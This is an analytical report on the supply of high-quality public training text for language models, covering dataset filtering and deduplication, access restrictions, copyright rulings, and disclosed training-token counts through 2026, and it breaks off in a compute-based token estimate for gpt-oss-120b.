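Two prominent developers have suggested that the shortage has already arrived, though neither gave a number of tokens. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that AI had reached "peak data". He compared data to fossil fuel and argued that computing power was still growing but data was not, because "we have but one internet", according to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. In January 2025 Elon Musk said on a livestream that AI training had exhausted "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in 2024, according to TRT World.

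Sutskever's statement holds up as a comparison of growth rates. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor that the data on the internet grows by about 7% a year. At that rate it takes ten years to double, while the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold every year. Developers still had unused text, however. The largest openly documented datasets of 2024 had 15 to 18 trillion tokens, a third or less of even the low estimate for good text on the indexed web. Low (2024) reports that Sutskever himself believed existing data could still take AI further. The Decoder points out that developers can copy data, unlike oil, although copying adds no new information.

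Musk's claim, if it is about the amount of usable public text, conflicts with Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, in which 2026 is the early end of the range. The claim needs a narrower definition of the stock. If only about 10 trillion tokens were good enough, as Epoch AI believed in 2022, then Llama 3 had passed the limit by April 2024. The claim could also be nearly right for a developer who relied on Common Crawl and kept only a tenth of it, or 13 trillion tokens. And because many pages repeat the same facts, a model might learn most of the information on the web long before it has been trained on every page. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects both Musk's and Sutskever's framing and notes that almost all the large models of recent years were trained on the public web. The public web excludes private stocks of data, which Epoch AI estimates are larger than the indexed web.

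### The weakest inputs

Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages in Google's index. Given the published ranges for the three inputs, it accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the variance in the logarithm of the stock. If Google published an exact count that matched the estimate, the range would shrink from 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens to roughly 315 to 825 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of pages in Google's index from search result counts. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, and measured how often each occurred in RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues' collection of clean web pages. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 300 million results for it, the index should contain about 300 billion pages. The estimates from different words varied widely, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages. The researchers used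 Google's interface for programmers, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. Using the ordinary page's counts would have halved the estimated stock to about 255 trillion tokens, or 51 trillion after keeping a fifth.

A bias towards English could make the estimate too low. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one survey put English at only 20% of the web's content. If the survey is right and the index has the same bias as Common Crawl, the stock could be 2.25 times larger. Neither method separates human writing from the growing number of pages that models have written, so a count of indexed pages may overstate the amount of human text.

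The web's growth rate is poorly known but matters less. Google's index, measured by the same word-count method, has hardly grown in a decade, although the number of internet users rises every year. Old pages may be disappearing about as fast as new ones appear, since studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Google may also be holding its index at a fixed size to save money. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for growth of 0% to 10% a year. Even if growth rose from 10% to 20% a year for ten years, the extra text would cover only one year's growth in dataset size.

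For the same reason, the exhaustion date is less uncertain than the stock estimate. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, moving from the median stock to either end of its 95% interval changes the date by only about 1.6 years. It is harder to tell whether 100 trillion unique tokens exist, because that number falls in the middle of the range for good text.

The answer depends directly on the quality share, for which the evidence is thin. The low end of 10% comes from an experiment by Marion and colleagues. Standard filters first cut a sample of Common Crawl to a fifth of its original size, and models then did best when trained on half of what remained, or 10% of the raw text. Villalobos and colleagues describe their 10–40% as a share of deduplicated text, but they apply it to a page count that has not been deduplicated. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* calls the 500 trillion tokens of the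 indexed web a figure "after deduplication", although the calculation has no such step. If much of the index is duplicate text, the supply of unique tokens is smaller than the estimate suggests. The quality share could also be lower in pages that Common Crawl has never collected. Epoch AI notes that the makers of FineWeb, a filtered web dataset, discarded about 85% of their tokens. Keeping the same 15% of the indexed web would leave 77 trillion tokens.

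## What filtering and access rules leave of the world's text

Epoch AI estimated that 10% to 40% of web text is usable. Several teams have since published how much text remained after they cleaned a large crawl, and their results suggest a share below 10% once near-copies are removed. Nearly all of them started with Common Crawl, which has collected web pages since 2007 and releases a new batch, called a snapshot, every month or two.

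### From 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion

DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a 2024 project, compared ways of cleaning the same web pages. Its starting collection has 240 trillion raw tokens, and its finished dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion. The starting figure is nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for Common Crawl, probably because Epoch AI counted each web address once and the DCLM collection includes repeat copies.

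One of the project's researchers, Shankar, in *Dataset Design for Large Language Models*, explains how the team got from one figure to the other:

| Stage | Documents left per 1,000 | Tokens (trillion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text extraction | 1,000 | 240 |
| Language and rule-based filters | 199 | About 48 |
| Deduplication | 137 | About 33 |
| Quality classifier | 14 | 3.8 |

The two middle token counts are estimates that assume documents of average length.

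A web page's code mixes the article with menus, adverts and layout instructions. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version, but it keeps much of the clutter. In Shankar's example, a 1990 newspaper article about antiques markets has the site's list of sections above it and its terms of service below. The DCLM team trained small models on text from different extraction programs and scored them on CORE, an average over 22 tests on which 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Training on Common Crawl's plain text gave a score of 20.7. Two stricter programs gave 24.1 and 24.5, and the team chose the one that scored 24.1 because it ran eight times faster.

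Next, a language detector discarded all non-English documents, about half of the total. Simple rules then removed pages that were too short, too long, repetitive or from blocked sites. One of the repetitive pages was a photo gallery whose only text was "photo No. 1", "photo No. 2" and so on.

The team removed duplicates with a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. The program converts each run of 13 tokens in a paragraph into several positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. If all those bits are already 1, the same run has almost certainly appeared before. The program deletes a paragraph when more than 80% of its runs are repeats, and applies a similar test to whole documents. Because the filter stores only bits, it needs far less memory than a list of all the text.

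In the last step, the team trained a small classifier on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages, scored every remaining document, and kept the top 10%. The good examples were mostly answers that GPT-4 and other models had written to users' instructions, along with popular explanations from a Reddit forum. These worked better than Wikipedia as examples, and Shankar admits that nobody on the team knows why. Sixteen of the researchers also labelled about 500 documents by quality, but the classifiers that agreed with them most did not produce the best training data.

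Even the figure of 3.8 trillion tokens overstates the amount of distinct text. To save time and memory, the team had split the collection into 100 parts and deduplicated each separately, so up to 100 copies of a page could survive. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 80% of DCLM-Baseline consists of near-duplicates and that only 1.0 trillion tokens are unique. Shankar says the team did not know this when it published. By this count, unique text amounts to 0.4% of the 240 trillion raw tokens.

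### The cost of strict filters

The DCLM team chose its 10% cut-off by experiment. It trained models with 7 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from three versions of the dataset:

| Share of documents kept | CORE score | MMLU score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |

The model trained on the loosest version did no better on MMLU than random guessing, which scores 25. The strictest filter produced the best score because its tokens were, on average, more useful.

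But these models trained on only about 138 billion tokens each, and even the strictest filter left far more than that. A developer training at that scale loses nothing by discarding text. A developer who used only DCLM-Baseline for a run of 15 trillion tokens, the length of Llama 3's training, would have to go through it four times. Because the dataset contains duplicates, the model would process each unique token about 15 times on average.

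Su and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia therefore tried to keep more of the good text. Switching from one standard extraction program to another raised the yield of the same 13 snapshots from 994 billion to 1,380 billion tokens after deduplication. They also found that the usual hand-written rules deleted 18% of the text that a quality classifier rated highly, so they applied the rules only to the lower-rated pages.

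The biggest change Su and colleagues made was to combine three classifiers and accept a page if any of them rated it highly. Classifiers differ greatly in which pages they select. When the researchers compared DCLM's classifier with one that looks for educational value, only 10% of the pages in either classifier's top group were in both. The combination rated 25% of tokens as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for each classifier alone.

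The resulting dataset, Nemotron-CC, has 6.3 trillion tokens. Of these, 4.4 trillion are original web text with near-duplicates removed across the whole collection. The other 1.9 trillion are synthetic, mostly rephrased web pages and question-and-answer pairs based on web pages.

Su and colleagues first trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, 73% of them from the dataset under test. The model trained on full Nemotron-CC scored 53.0 on MMLU, about the same as the 53.4 scored by the model trained on DCLM-Baseline. A model trained on a subset with only the best 1.1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, nearly half of them synthetic, scored 59.0, so a small and selective dataset was still the better choice for a short run.

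In the second test, Su and colleagues trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had also trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its average across ten benchmarks was only slightly higher than Llama's, at 64.7 against 64.2, and Llama was ahead on six of them. Su and colleagues also used only their high-quality text for the last 6 trillion tokens, so the run did not test loose filtering alone. It showed that a larger, less strictly filtered dataset can support a long run. But they did not train a model for 15 trillion tokens on DCLM-Baseline for comparison, so it remains unclear from this experiment whether extra unique text beats repeated passes over a stricter selection.

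*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over the ten times larger set from which the classifier had selected it. With the same total number of training tokens, the ten passes could produce the better model. A developer short of good text may therefore do better to reuse it than to add poor text, at least up to a point.

### Counting copies

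Duplicates also explain why published datasets differ so much in size. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes RedPajama-V2, a dataset of English, German, French, Spanish and Italian text from 84 Common Crawl snapshots. It was released almost unfiltered, with quality scores so that users could do their own filtering. The full dataset has 123.7 trillion tokens. Removing the pages that a simple language model scores as least like Wikipedia reduces it to 50.7 trillion, and then removing exact copies leaves 30.4 trillion, a quarter of the original.

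That is well within Epoch AI's 10–40%, but exact matching misses copies that differ by even one word, such as a news story with a new date at the top. To build FineWeb, the company Hugging Face extracted English text from 96 snapshots and had 36 trillion tokens after basic filters (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). It then looked for near-copies with a method called MinHash.

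MinHash breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words, gives every run a number by a fixed formula, and records the smallest number. If s is the share of runs that two pages have in common, out of all the runs in either, then the two smallest numbers match with probability s. FineWeb repeats this with 112 formulas, arranged in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The probability of that is

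P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two pages that share half their runs have a 5% chance of counting as duplicates. The chance rises to 77% if they share three-quarters of their runs, and to over 99.9% if they share nine-tenths.

When Penedo and colleagues applied this test across all the snapshots at once, the 36 trillion tokens shrank to 4 trillion. To their surprise, models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on text with the duplicates left in. They then examined a 2013 snapshot that had lost about 90% of its text because the same pages also appeared in later snapshots. A model trained on 171 billion tokens of the deleted text performed better than one trained on the 31 billion tokens that survived. Much of the surviving text was adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

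A likely explanation is that good pages stay online for years, so crawlers collect them repeatedly, while a page that turns up only once is more often junk. Removing the copies removes the extra weight this gives good pages. Penedo and colleagues therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, and further filters reduced this to the 15 trillion published as FineWeb. Because copies remain across snapshots, one pass over FineWeb includes many pages several times. FineWeb-Edu, a stricter selection of educational pages, has 1.3 trillion tokens, of which Su and colleagues count only 0.2 trillion as unique.

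| Dataset | Languages | Published size (trillion tokens) | Unique web text (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| RedPajama-V2, filtered | Five | 30.4 | Below 30.4 |
| FineWeb | English | 15 | About 4 or less |
| DCLM-Baseline | English | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | English | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Nemotron-CC | English | 6.3 | 4.4 |

FineWeb and Nemotron-CC used different software and rules, but each contains about 4 trillion unique tokens of English. If 45% of the 130 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimates are in Common Crawl are English, the raw stock is about 59 trillion, and Nemotron-CC kept 7.5% of it. That share is below Epoch AI's range, even though Nemotron-CC includes 1.3 trillion tokens that its own classifiers put in the two lowest quality groups. Applying the same 7.5% to the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web gives about 38 trillion unique tokens, compared with 102 trillion at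 Epoch AI's midpoint of 20%. This estimate is rough because the pages Common Crawl has missed may be more or less repetitive than those it has.

Most of the growth in later datasets has come from sources other than new human text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an Nvidia model report, describes adding more than 2.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Some came from three new snapshots, but 2.1 trillion came from rephrasing existing pages of fairly good quality. Nvidia also translated pages from nine languages into English, and later found that its classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative translations, including advertisements.

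ÜberWeb, described in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI, 2026), is larger still. It was built entirely from public sources, and part of it went into the 17 trillion training tokens of a model called Trinity Large. Its English web text comes from DCLM, FineWeb and Nemotron-CC, which are three selections from the same archive and must overlap heavily. The company's methods also include synthetic rephrasing, so not all of the 20 trillion tokens are human writing. The amount of unique human text is probably a good deal smaller.

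DatologyAI's results also suggest that careful selection reduces the amount of text a developer needs. Its 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, outperformed another company's 1.2-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 28 trillion tokens with about ten times the compute. The tests were multiple-choice exams in 14 languages, and DatologyAI sells data selection as a service, so the advantage may be smaller in other uses.

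### Other languages, PDFs, books and code

For 13 languages other than English, DatologyAI used FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb. Together they have 3.7 trillion tokens. Russian has the most, with 1.0 trillion, followed by Chinese with 743 billion and German with 407 billion, while Hindi has only 25 billion. These counts also depend heavily on how the text is filtered. RedPajama-V2, which filters more lightly, has 3.0 trillion tokens of German, about seven times as many as FineWeb2.

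The Chinese total is a sixth of the English text in Nemotron-CC, although Chinese has over a billion speakers. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, where outside crawlers cannot collect it. W3Techs, which surveys the languages of websites, finds Chinese on only a little over 1% of sites, and Chinese commentators often cite such figures as evidence of a shortage. The government has responded by trying to get organisations to share their data. In November 2024 the National Data Administration published a plan for more than 100 "trusted data spaces" by 2028, in which companies and public bodies can exchange data under agreed rules. Because the target is a number of data spaces, it is hard to say how many tokens of training text the plan would add.

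PDF files add reports, theses and manuals that never appear as ordinary web pages. Hugging Face's FinePDFs, released in September 2025, contains about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents. The Stack v2, a code dataset that the BigCode project released in 2024, provides a training set of roughly 900 billion tokens.

Printed books are harder to obtain. Harvard's 2025 Institutional Books collection has 242 billion tokens from about 983,000 scanned volumes, or about 246,000 per volume. Google said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million books. At Harvard's average length, those books would hold about 10 trillion tokens, but many are still in copyright and Google does not release the full text.

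| Open source of text | Tokens (trillion) |
|---|---:|
| English web pages (Nemotron-CC, without synthetic text) | 4.4 |
| Web pages in 13 other languages (FineWeb2) | 3.7 |
| PDFs (FinePDFs) | 3.0 |
| Code (The Stack v2) | 0.9 |
| Scanned books (Harvard) | 0.2 |
| Total | 12.2 |

A developer who used all of these would have about an eighth of 100 trillion tokens. Adding every book Google has scanned would bring the total to roughly 22 trillion. Large companies can gather more because they run their own crawlers and hold private data, but to reach 100 trillion they would need about eight times as much unique text as the best open collections contain.

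### Permission to use the text

Website owners have also begun to withhold text from AI developers, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. It found that in a single year new restrictions had closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, an older filtered crawl, and 28% of those from C4's most important and actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of service, which are separate from robots.txt, restricted 45% of C4.

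The losses are therefore concentrated in the sources that developers value most. But robots.txt is only a request, which crawlers can ignore. Technical blocking is harder to get around. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers pages for about a fifth of all websites, began to block AI crawlers by default on sites that newly joined its service, and introduced a system that lets owners charge for access. Neither robots.txt nor blocking deletes the copies in Common Crawl's older snapshots, so both slow the growth of the supply more than they reduce the existing stock.

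Courts have reached mixed conclusions on copyright. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and so needed no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after the June ruling, another federal judge decided a similar case in Meta's favour, but wrote that training without permission would often be illegal if the authors could show harm to the market for their work. Earlier in 2025 a court in Delaware had rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool.

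European law lets developers copy publicly available text for data mining unless the owner has opted out by reserving the rights. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics because its models had memorised them.

None of these decisions limits how much text a developer may train on. The US decisions favour developers who buy their copies, and the Anthropic settlement shows how expensive it can be to use pirated ones. The rulings on books offer only indirect guidance on web pages, which most training sets depend on.

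### Pages written by AI

New crawls also contain a growing amount of machine-written text. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran a detection program on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl. The share of new articles that the program classed as mainly AI-written rose quickly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, reached about half by late 2024, and then levelled off. Ahrefs, which makes search-engine software, examined 900,000 web pages that its crawler first found in April 2025. It detected some AI-written text on 74% of them, but classed only 2.5% as entirely AI-written.

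The two results are compatible, because many people now write with a model's help and such pages are hard to classify. Detection programs also mistake human text for machine text and the reverse. The share of machine-written text is lower in the whole archive than among new pages. RedPajama-V2, for example, ends in April 2023, so nearly all of its text is older than the change. But developers who count on future crawls for more human writing may find that perhaps half of each year's new articles are not human-written.

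### Paying people to write

Developers could try to commission the missing text, but Epoch AI's figure of 70 trillion words a year from 10 million people depends on very generous assumptions. Each person would have to write 19,200 words a day, 365 days a year. A typist can copy text at that speed, but few people can compose anything worth reading so quickly.

Suppose instead that each writer produces 2,000 words a day on 250 working days. Ten million writers would produce 5 trillion words a year, or about 6 trillion tokens. To reach 100 trillion tokens in a year, developers would have to employ 160 million people, nearly the entire workforce of the United States. At $30,000 each, their wages would total $4.8 trillion.

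Existing books would cost about $12,000 per million tokens, compared with $48,000 for newly commissioned text. The estimate for books assumes the $3,000 per book that Anthropic agreed to pay and the average length of Harvard's books. Commissioning text makes more sense in small amounts, where little good text exists, such as worked solutions to specialist problems.

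## The largest training sets disclosed by late 2026

The best open collections hold about 12 trillion unique tokens, but several developers have trained models on two to four times as many tokens. The developers' published totals, like the Tencent forecast, count training tokens, so they may include repeated and synthetic text.

### Developers' own figures

The table below relies mainly on developers' reports and model cards, such as *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), because second-hand totals can be misleading. For example, Epoch AI lists 9 trillion for DBRX, a 2024 model from Databricks, but *synthetic pretraining tracker* (Tramel, 2026) quotes the company's own figure of 12 trillion tokens. Epoch AI probably converted the tokens into words, at three words to every four tokens. Only the counts for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 in the table come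 from Epoch AI.

| Model | Date | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | Data |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 | 70 | 15 | Text |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72 | 72 | 18 | Text |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | Text |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 | 17 | 40 | Text, images, video |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 | 17 | 22 | Text, images, video |
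| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 235 | 22 | 36 | Text |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | Text |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 2026 | 310 | 15 | 48 | Text, images, video, audio |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 2026 | 1,020 | 42 | 27 | Text |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | June 2026 | 284 | 13 | 32 | Text |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | Text |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | Not stated at launch | Text, images, video |
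| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 314 | 13.2 | 12.5 | Text |
| LLM-jp-4 32B | October 2026 | 32 | 3.8 | 10.5 | Text |

MiMo-V2.5, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, has the largest disclosed total, at just under 50 trillion tokens. Newer models do not always train on more text. The Japanese model LLM-jp-4 trained on fewer tokens than Llama 3 had two and a half years earlier. Each developer counts tokens with its own tokenizer, so a gap as small as the one between 33 and 36 trillion may not reflect a difference in the amount of text.

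Qwen3 was trained on twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5, which was released seven months earlier. Alibaba expanded its coverage from 29 languages to 119 and extracted text from PDF-like documents with a vision-language model. It also used earlier Qwen models to write textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code, which added trillions of synthetic tokens. The first stage of training used more than 30 trillion tokens of general text. The second added about 5 trillion tokens with a higher share of science, code and reasoning, and a short final stage used long documents.

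DeepSeek more than doubled its training tokens between V3 and V4, in about 18 months. The company built a larger multilingual collection and prioritised long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. It also removed mass-produced and templated web pages, because training on machine-written text can make models worse. The collection has "more than 32T tokens", and the two V4 models trained on 32 and 33 trillion, so each made roughly one pass over it, though the collection may still contain duplicates.

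### The conflicting figures for Llama 4

Epoch AI's table gives 30 trillion tokens for every Llama 4 model. The number probably comes from the launch announcement, in which Meta put its "overall data mixture" at more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. But the model card, Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, gives about 40 trillion for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick.

The announcement gives the size of the collection, while the model card gives the number of tokens used in training. If the collection held close to 30 trillion tokens, Scout's training covered it about 1.3 times, and Maverick's covered roughly three-quarters of it.

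Epoch AI's compute estimates fit the model card. With 17 billion active parameters, the formula 6ND gives 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 40 trillion tokens and 2.2 × 10²⁴ for 22 trillion, which match the table's compute column. Scout's figure for a forecast about training tokens is therefore 40 trillion.

Meta trains partly on data that its competitors cannot get. According to the model card, the data includes public posts from Instagram and Facebook and people's conversations with Meta's chatbot. Meta does not give a full list of its sources. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades companies on disclosure, gives Meta a score of zero on whether it names the largest public datasets it used.

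### How much of MiMo-V2.5's data is text

MiMo-V2.5 accepts text, images, video and audio. Two smaller networks, called encoders, turn pictures and sound into numbers that the language model can use. The model card, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5*, describes five stages of training:

1. Text pretraining builds the language model.
2. A short warm-up trains the projectors, small networks that connect the encoders to the language model.
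3. Multimodal pretraining uses a large collection of mixed media.
4. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to carry out tasks with tools. During this stage the longest input it can handle grows from 32,000 tokens to 1 million.
5. In reinforcement learning and distillation, the model practises tasks and learns from several specialised teacher models.

Xiaomi gives a total of about 48 trillion tokens without dividing it by stage or medium. In one place on the model card, Xiaomi presents the total as pretraining data, and in another uses it to introduce all five training stages. The difference between the two readings is probably small, since fine-tuning normally uses far less data than pretraining.

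The larger model in the same family offers a rough guide to the split between text and other data. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* card describes that model as a language model, lists no image or audio encoder, and gives 27 trillion training tokens. If the first stage of MiMo-V2.5 used a similar amount of text, about 21 trillion tokens remain for the other stages. Some of those must also be text, because multimodal training data includes captions and documents that mix words with pictures. If half of them were text, MiMo-V2.5 would have been trained on about 37.5 trillion text tokens. Text would have to make up at least 43% of the remainder to pass Qwen3's 36 trillion, so it is unclear whether MiMo-V2.5 set a record for text.

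Images and video could supply many more tokens. At the 22 tokens per image or second of video that Epoch AI assumed in 2024, 21 trillion tokens would be about a twentieth of the public stock. A developer could therefore reach 100 trillion by adding video, if it let video dominate the mixture. That may not be a good use of compute. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed budget between text and images, and the best results came from mixing in a low share of images from the start. Developers had usually added them late and at a high share, often half or more.

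MiMo-V2.5 also shows that a record token count may be a poor guide to ability. Xiaomi tested MiMo-V2.5 and the Pro version before fine-tuning, and Pro scored higher on all 20 tests listed, although it had trained on little more than half as many tokens. Pro has 2.8 times as many active parameters and took more compute to train, about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 4.3 × 10²⁴. The tests cover text, code and mathematics, so they don't measure what MiMo-V2.5 learned from images and sound.

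### The pace since Llama 3

For the first year after Llama 3, disclosed training runs grew as fast as the Tencent researchers had projected. At their rate of 2.7-fold a year, 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 would become 40 trillion by April 2025, the figure Meta gave for Scout. The same trend would have reached 100 trillion in about March 2026 and more than 200 trillion by December. But the largest total in the table is 48 trillion, a fifth more than Scout's, and different tokenizers could account for that gap.

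Xiaomi dates MiMo-V2.5 only to 2026. If it came out about two years after Llama 3, the average growth over the whole period was

(48/15)^(1/2) ≈ 1.8-fold a year

At that rate, the record would reach 100 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. But the average combines a fast year with a slow one. The record grew only about 1.2-fold from Scout to MiMo-V2.5, and at that pace it would not reach 100 trillion until about 2030.

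The largest disclosed text-only training sets have not clearly grown since April 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came 14 months after Qwen3 and used slightly fewer tokens. Another developer may have published a higher token count for a less prominent model, but that count would have to be more than twice Xiaomi's to confirm the forecast.

Kimi K3 could be an exception. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. Kimi K2 was trained on about 484 tokens per active parameter, and at that ratio K3 would have been trained on 50 trillion tokens. This figure is only a guess, because Moonshot chose a new ratio for K3, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

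### Why growth slowed

Developers had enough compute for longer runs, at least for their smaller models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴. With the compute it used for Pro, DeepSeek could have trained Flash on 124 trillion tokens. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the French company Mistral trained Large 4, which has 49 billion active parameters, for about two months on 4,000 Blackwell GPUs. At 40% of the chips' 16-bit speed, that comes to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for 70 trillion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models often run less efficiently, so Mistral may have managed only half as many. But Mistral used only 4,000 GPUs, while OpenAI used 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

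A shortage of good text fits this pattern best. V4-Pro has nearly four times as many active parameters as V4-Flash, but DeepSeek trained them on almost the same number of tokens. Alibaba likewise used 36 trillion tokens for a Qwen3 model with only 600 million parameters. If size or budget had determined how long each model was trained, the token counts within a family should differ much more. The models in a family share a dataset, and three companies with very different models ended up with between 27 and 36 trillion tokens of text.

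The shortage is of high-quality text, since DeepSeek discarded pages it could have kept. It could also have trained on its collection a second and third time. Training on a poor or repeated token takes as much compute as training on a good new one, so a developer may stop long before it runs out of text. We can't tell from the token counts alone whether a developer lacked text or judged that more would bring too little benefit.

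Developers have also learned to get more out of each token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than MiMo-V2.5 on seven of the 12 tests for which Xiaomi lists both, after training on two-thirds as many tokens and with slightly fewer active parameters. However, the test settings differ in places, and part of MiMo's training went into images and sound. Moonshot reports that K3's design and training methods reach the same loss as K2's with about 2.5 times less compute. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic describes matching the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times less compute. At V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to active parameters, that much compute would cover less than 5 trillion tokens.

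Efficiency explains why a company with a small budget can do well on little text. It explains less well why the richest developers would stop adding more, because they can put any savings into a better model. Magic itself later used ten times as much compute, and the resulting model predicted text better than any open pretrained model.

Some of the compute has gone into larger models instead. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, so processing each token takes over three times as much compute. With the compute that DeepSeek spent on V4-Pro, Moonshot could have trained K3 on only 15.5 trillion tokens. Size can therefore limit the token count of the biggest models, but it cannot explain why small ones such as V4-Flash were also trained on only about 32 trillion.

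The remaining explanation is that developers moved compute into reinforcement learning. Moonshot makes a version of this argument in its technical report on K3. According to genaiassembling's summary in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, developers of open models spent two years improving what happens after pretraining, while most of their models stayed at around 1 trillion parameters. Moonshot created 51 million sandboxes for K3's training and evaluation. These are isolated virtual computers where the model could practise tasks during reinforcement learning. The text a model produces in such practice does not normally count towards its pretraining total.

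Moonshot's point is mainly about model size, and DeepSeek doubled its pretraining tokens over the same period while expanding its later training. It is hard to say how many tokens reinforcement learning displaced without knowing how companies divided their compute. Moonshot concluded that pretraining had to catch up. If other developers agree, training sets may start to grow faster again, provided they can find enough good data.

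### Models without a published count

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts for their leading models. Epoch AI's table, which ends in August 2025, has no entry for any Claude or Gemini model and gives only estimates for some other closed models. For example, it lists 6.2 trillion tokens for xAI's Grok-1, although Tramel's tracker marks that count as undisclosed. The forecast has failed so far for the models in the table above, but nobody outside these companies can say whether the same is true of theirs.

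The missing models are also the most likely to have reached 100 trillion tokens. Grok 4's training took about 50 times as much compute as V4-Pro's. If xAI had put all of it into pretraining at V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to active parameters, it would have used about seven times as many tokens (√50), or more than 230 trillion. The true figure is probably much lower, because xAI used part of the compute for reinforcement learning and larger models usually have lower ratios. Google and OpenAI face the same limits on public text as everyone else, although Google can also draw on its own web index, scanned books and YouTube.

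Outsiders can sometimes estimate how many tokens a model was trained on from the compute used to train it. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model than OpenAI's leading ones.

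## A model whose computing bill implies about 100 trillion tokens

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model that anyone can download, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data only as a text-only dataset with "trillions of tokens". The web version of the card still had this wording in June 2026.

But the card also states that the training run took 2.1 million H100-hours and that 5.1 billion of the model's 117 billion parameters are active. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU, and an H100-hour is one H100 running for an hour. A cluster of 10,000 would finish the run in about nine days. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour per GPU, the run would cost about $4 million to $6 million.

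### From GPU-hours to tokens

If t is the chip time in seconds, P the chip's peak speed and u the share of that speed it achieves, called utilisation, the run performs t × P × u operations. Each token takes about 6N operations, where N is the number of active parameters. The number of training tokens is therefore

D = tPu / 6N

For gpt-oss-120b the calculation runs as follows:

1. 2.1 million hours × 3,600 = 7.56 × 10⁹ seconds of chip time.
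2. At 16-bit precision an H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the chips could have done 7.48 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed.
3. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40% utilisation, the total is 2.99 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
4. Each token takes 6 × 5.1 billion = 3.06 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and dividing by this gives 98 trillion tokens.

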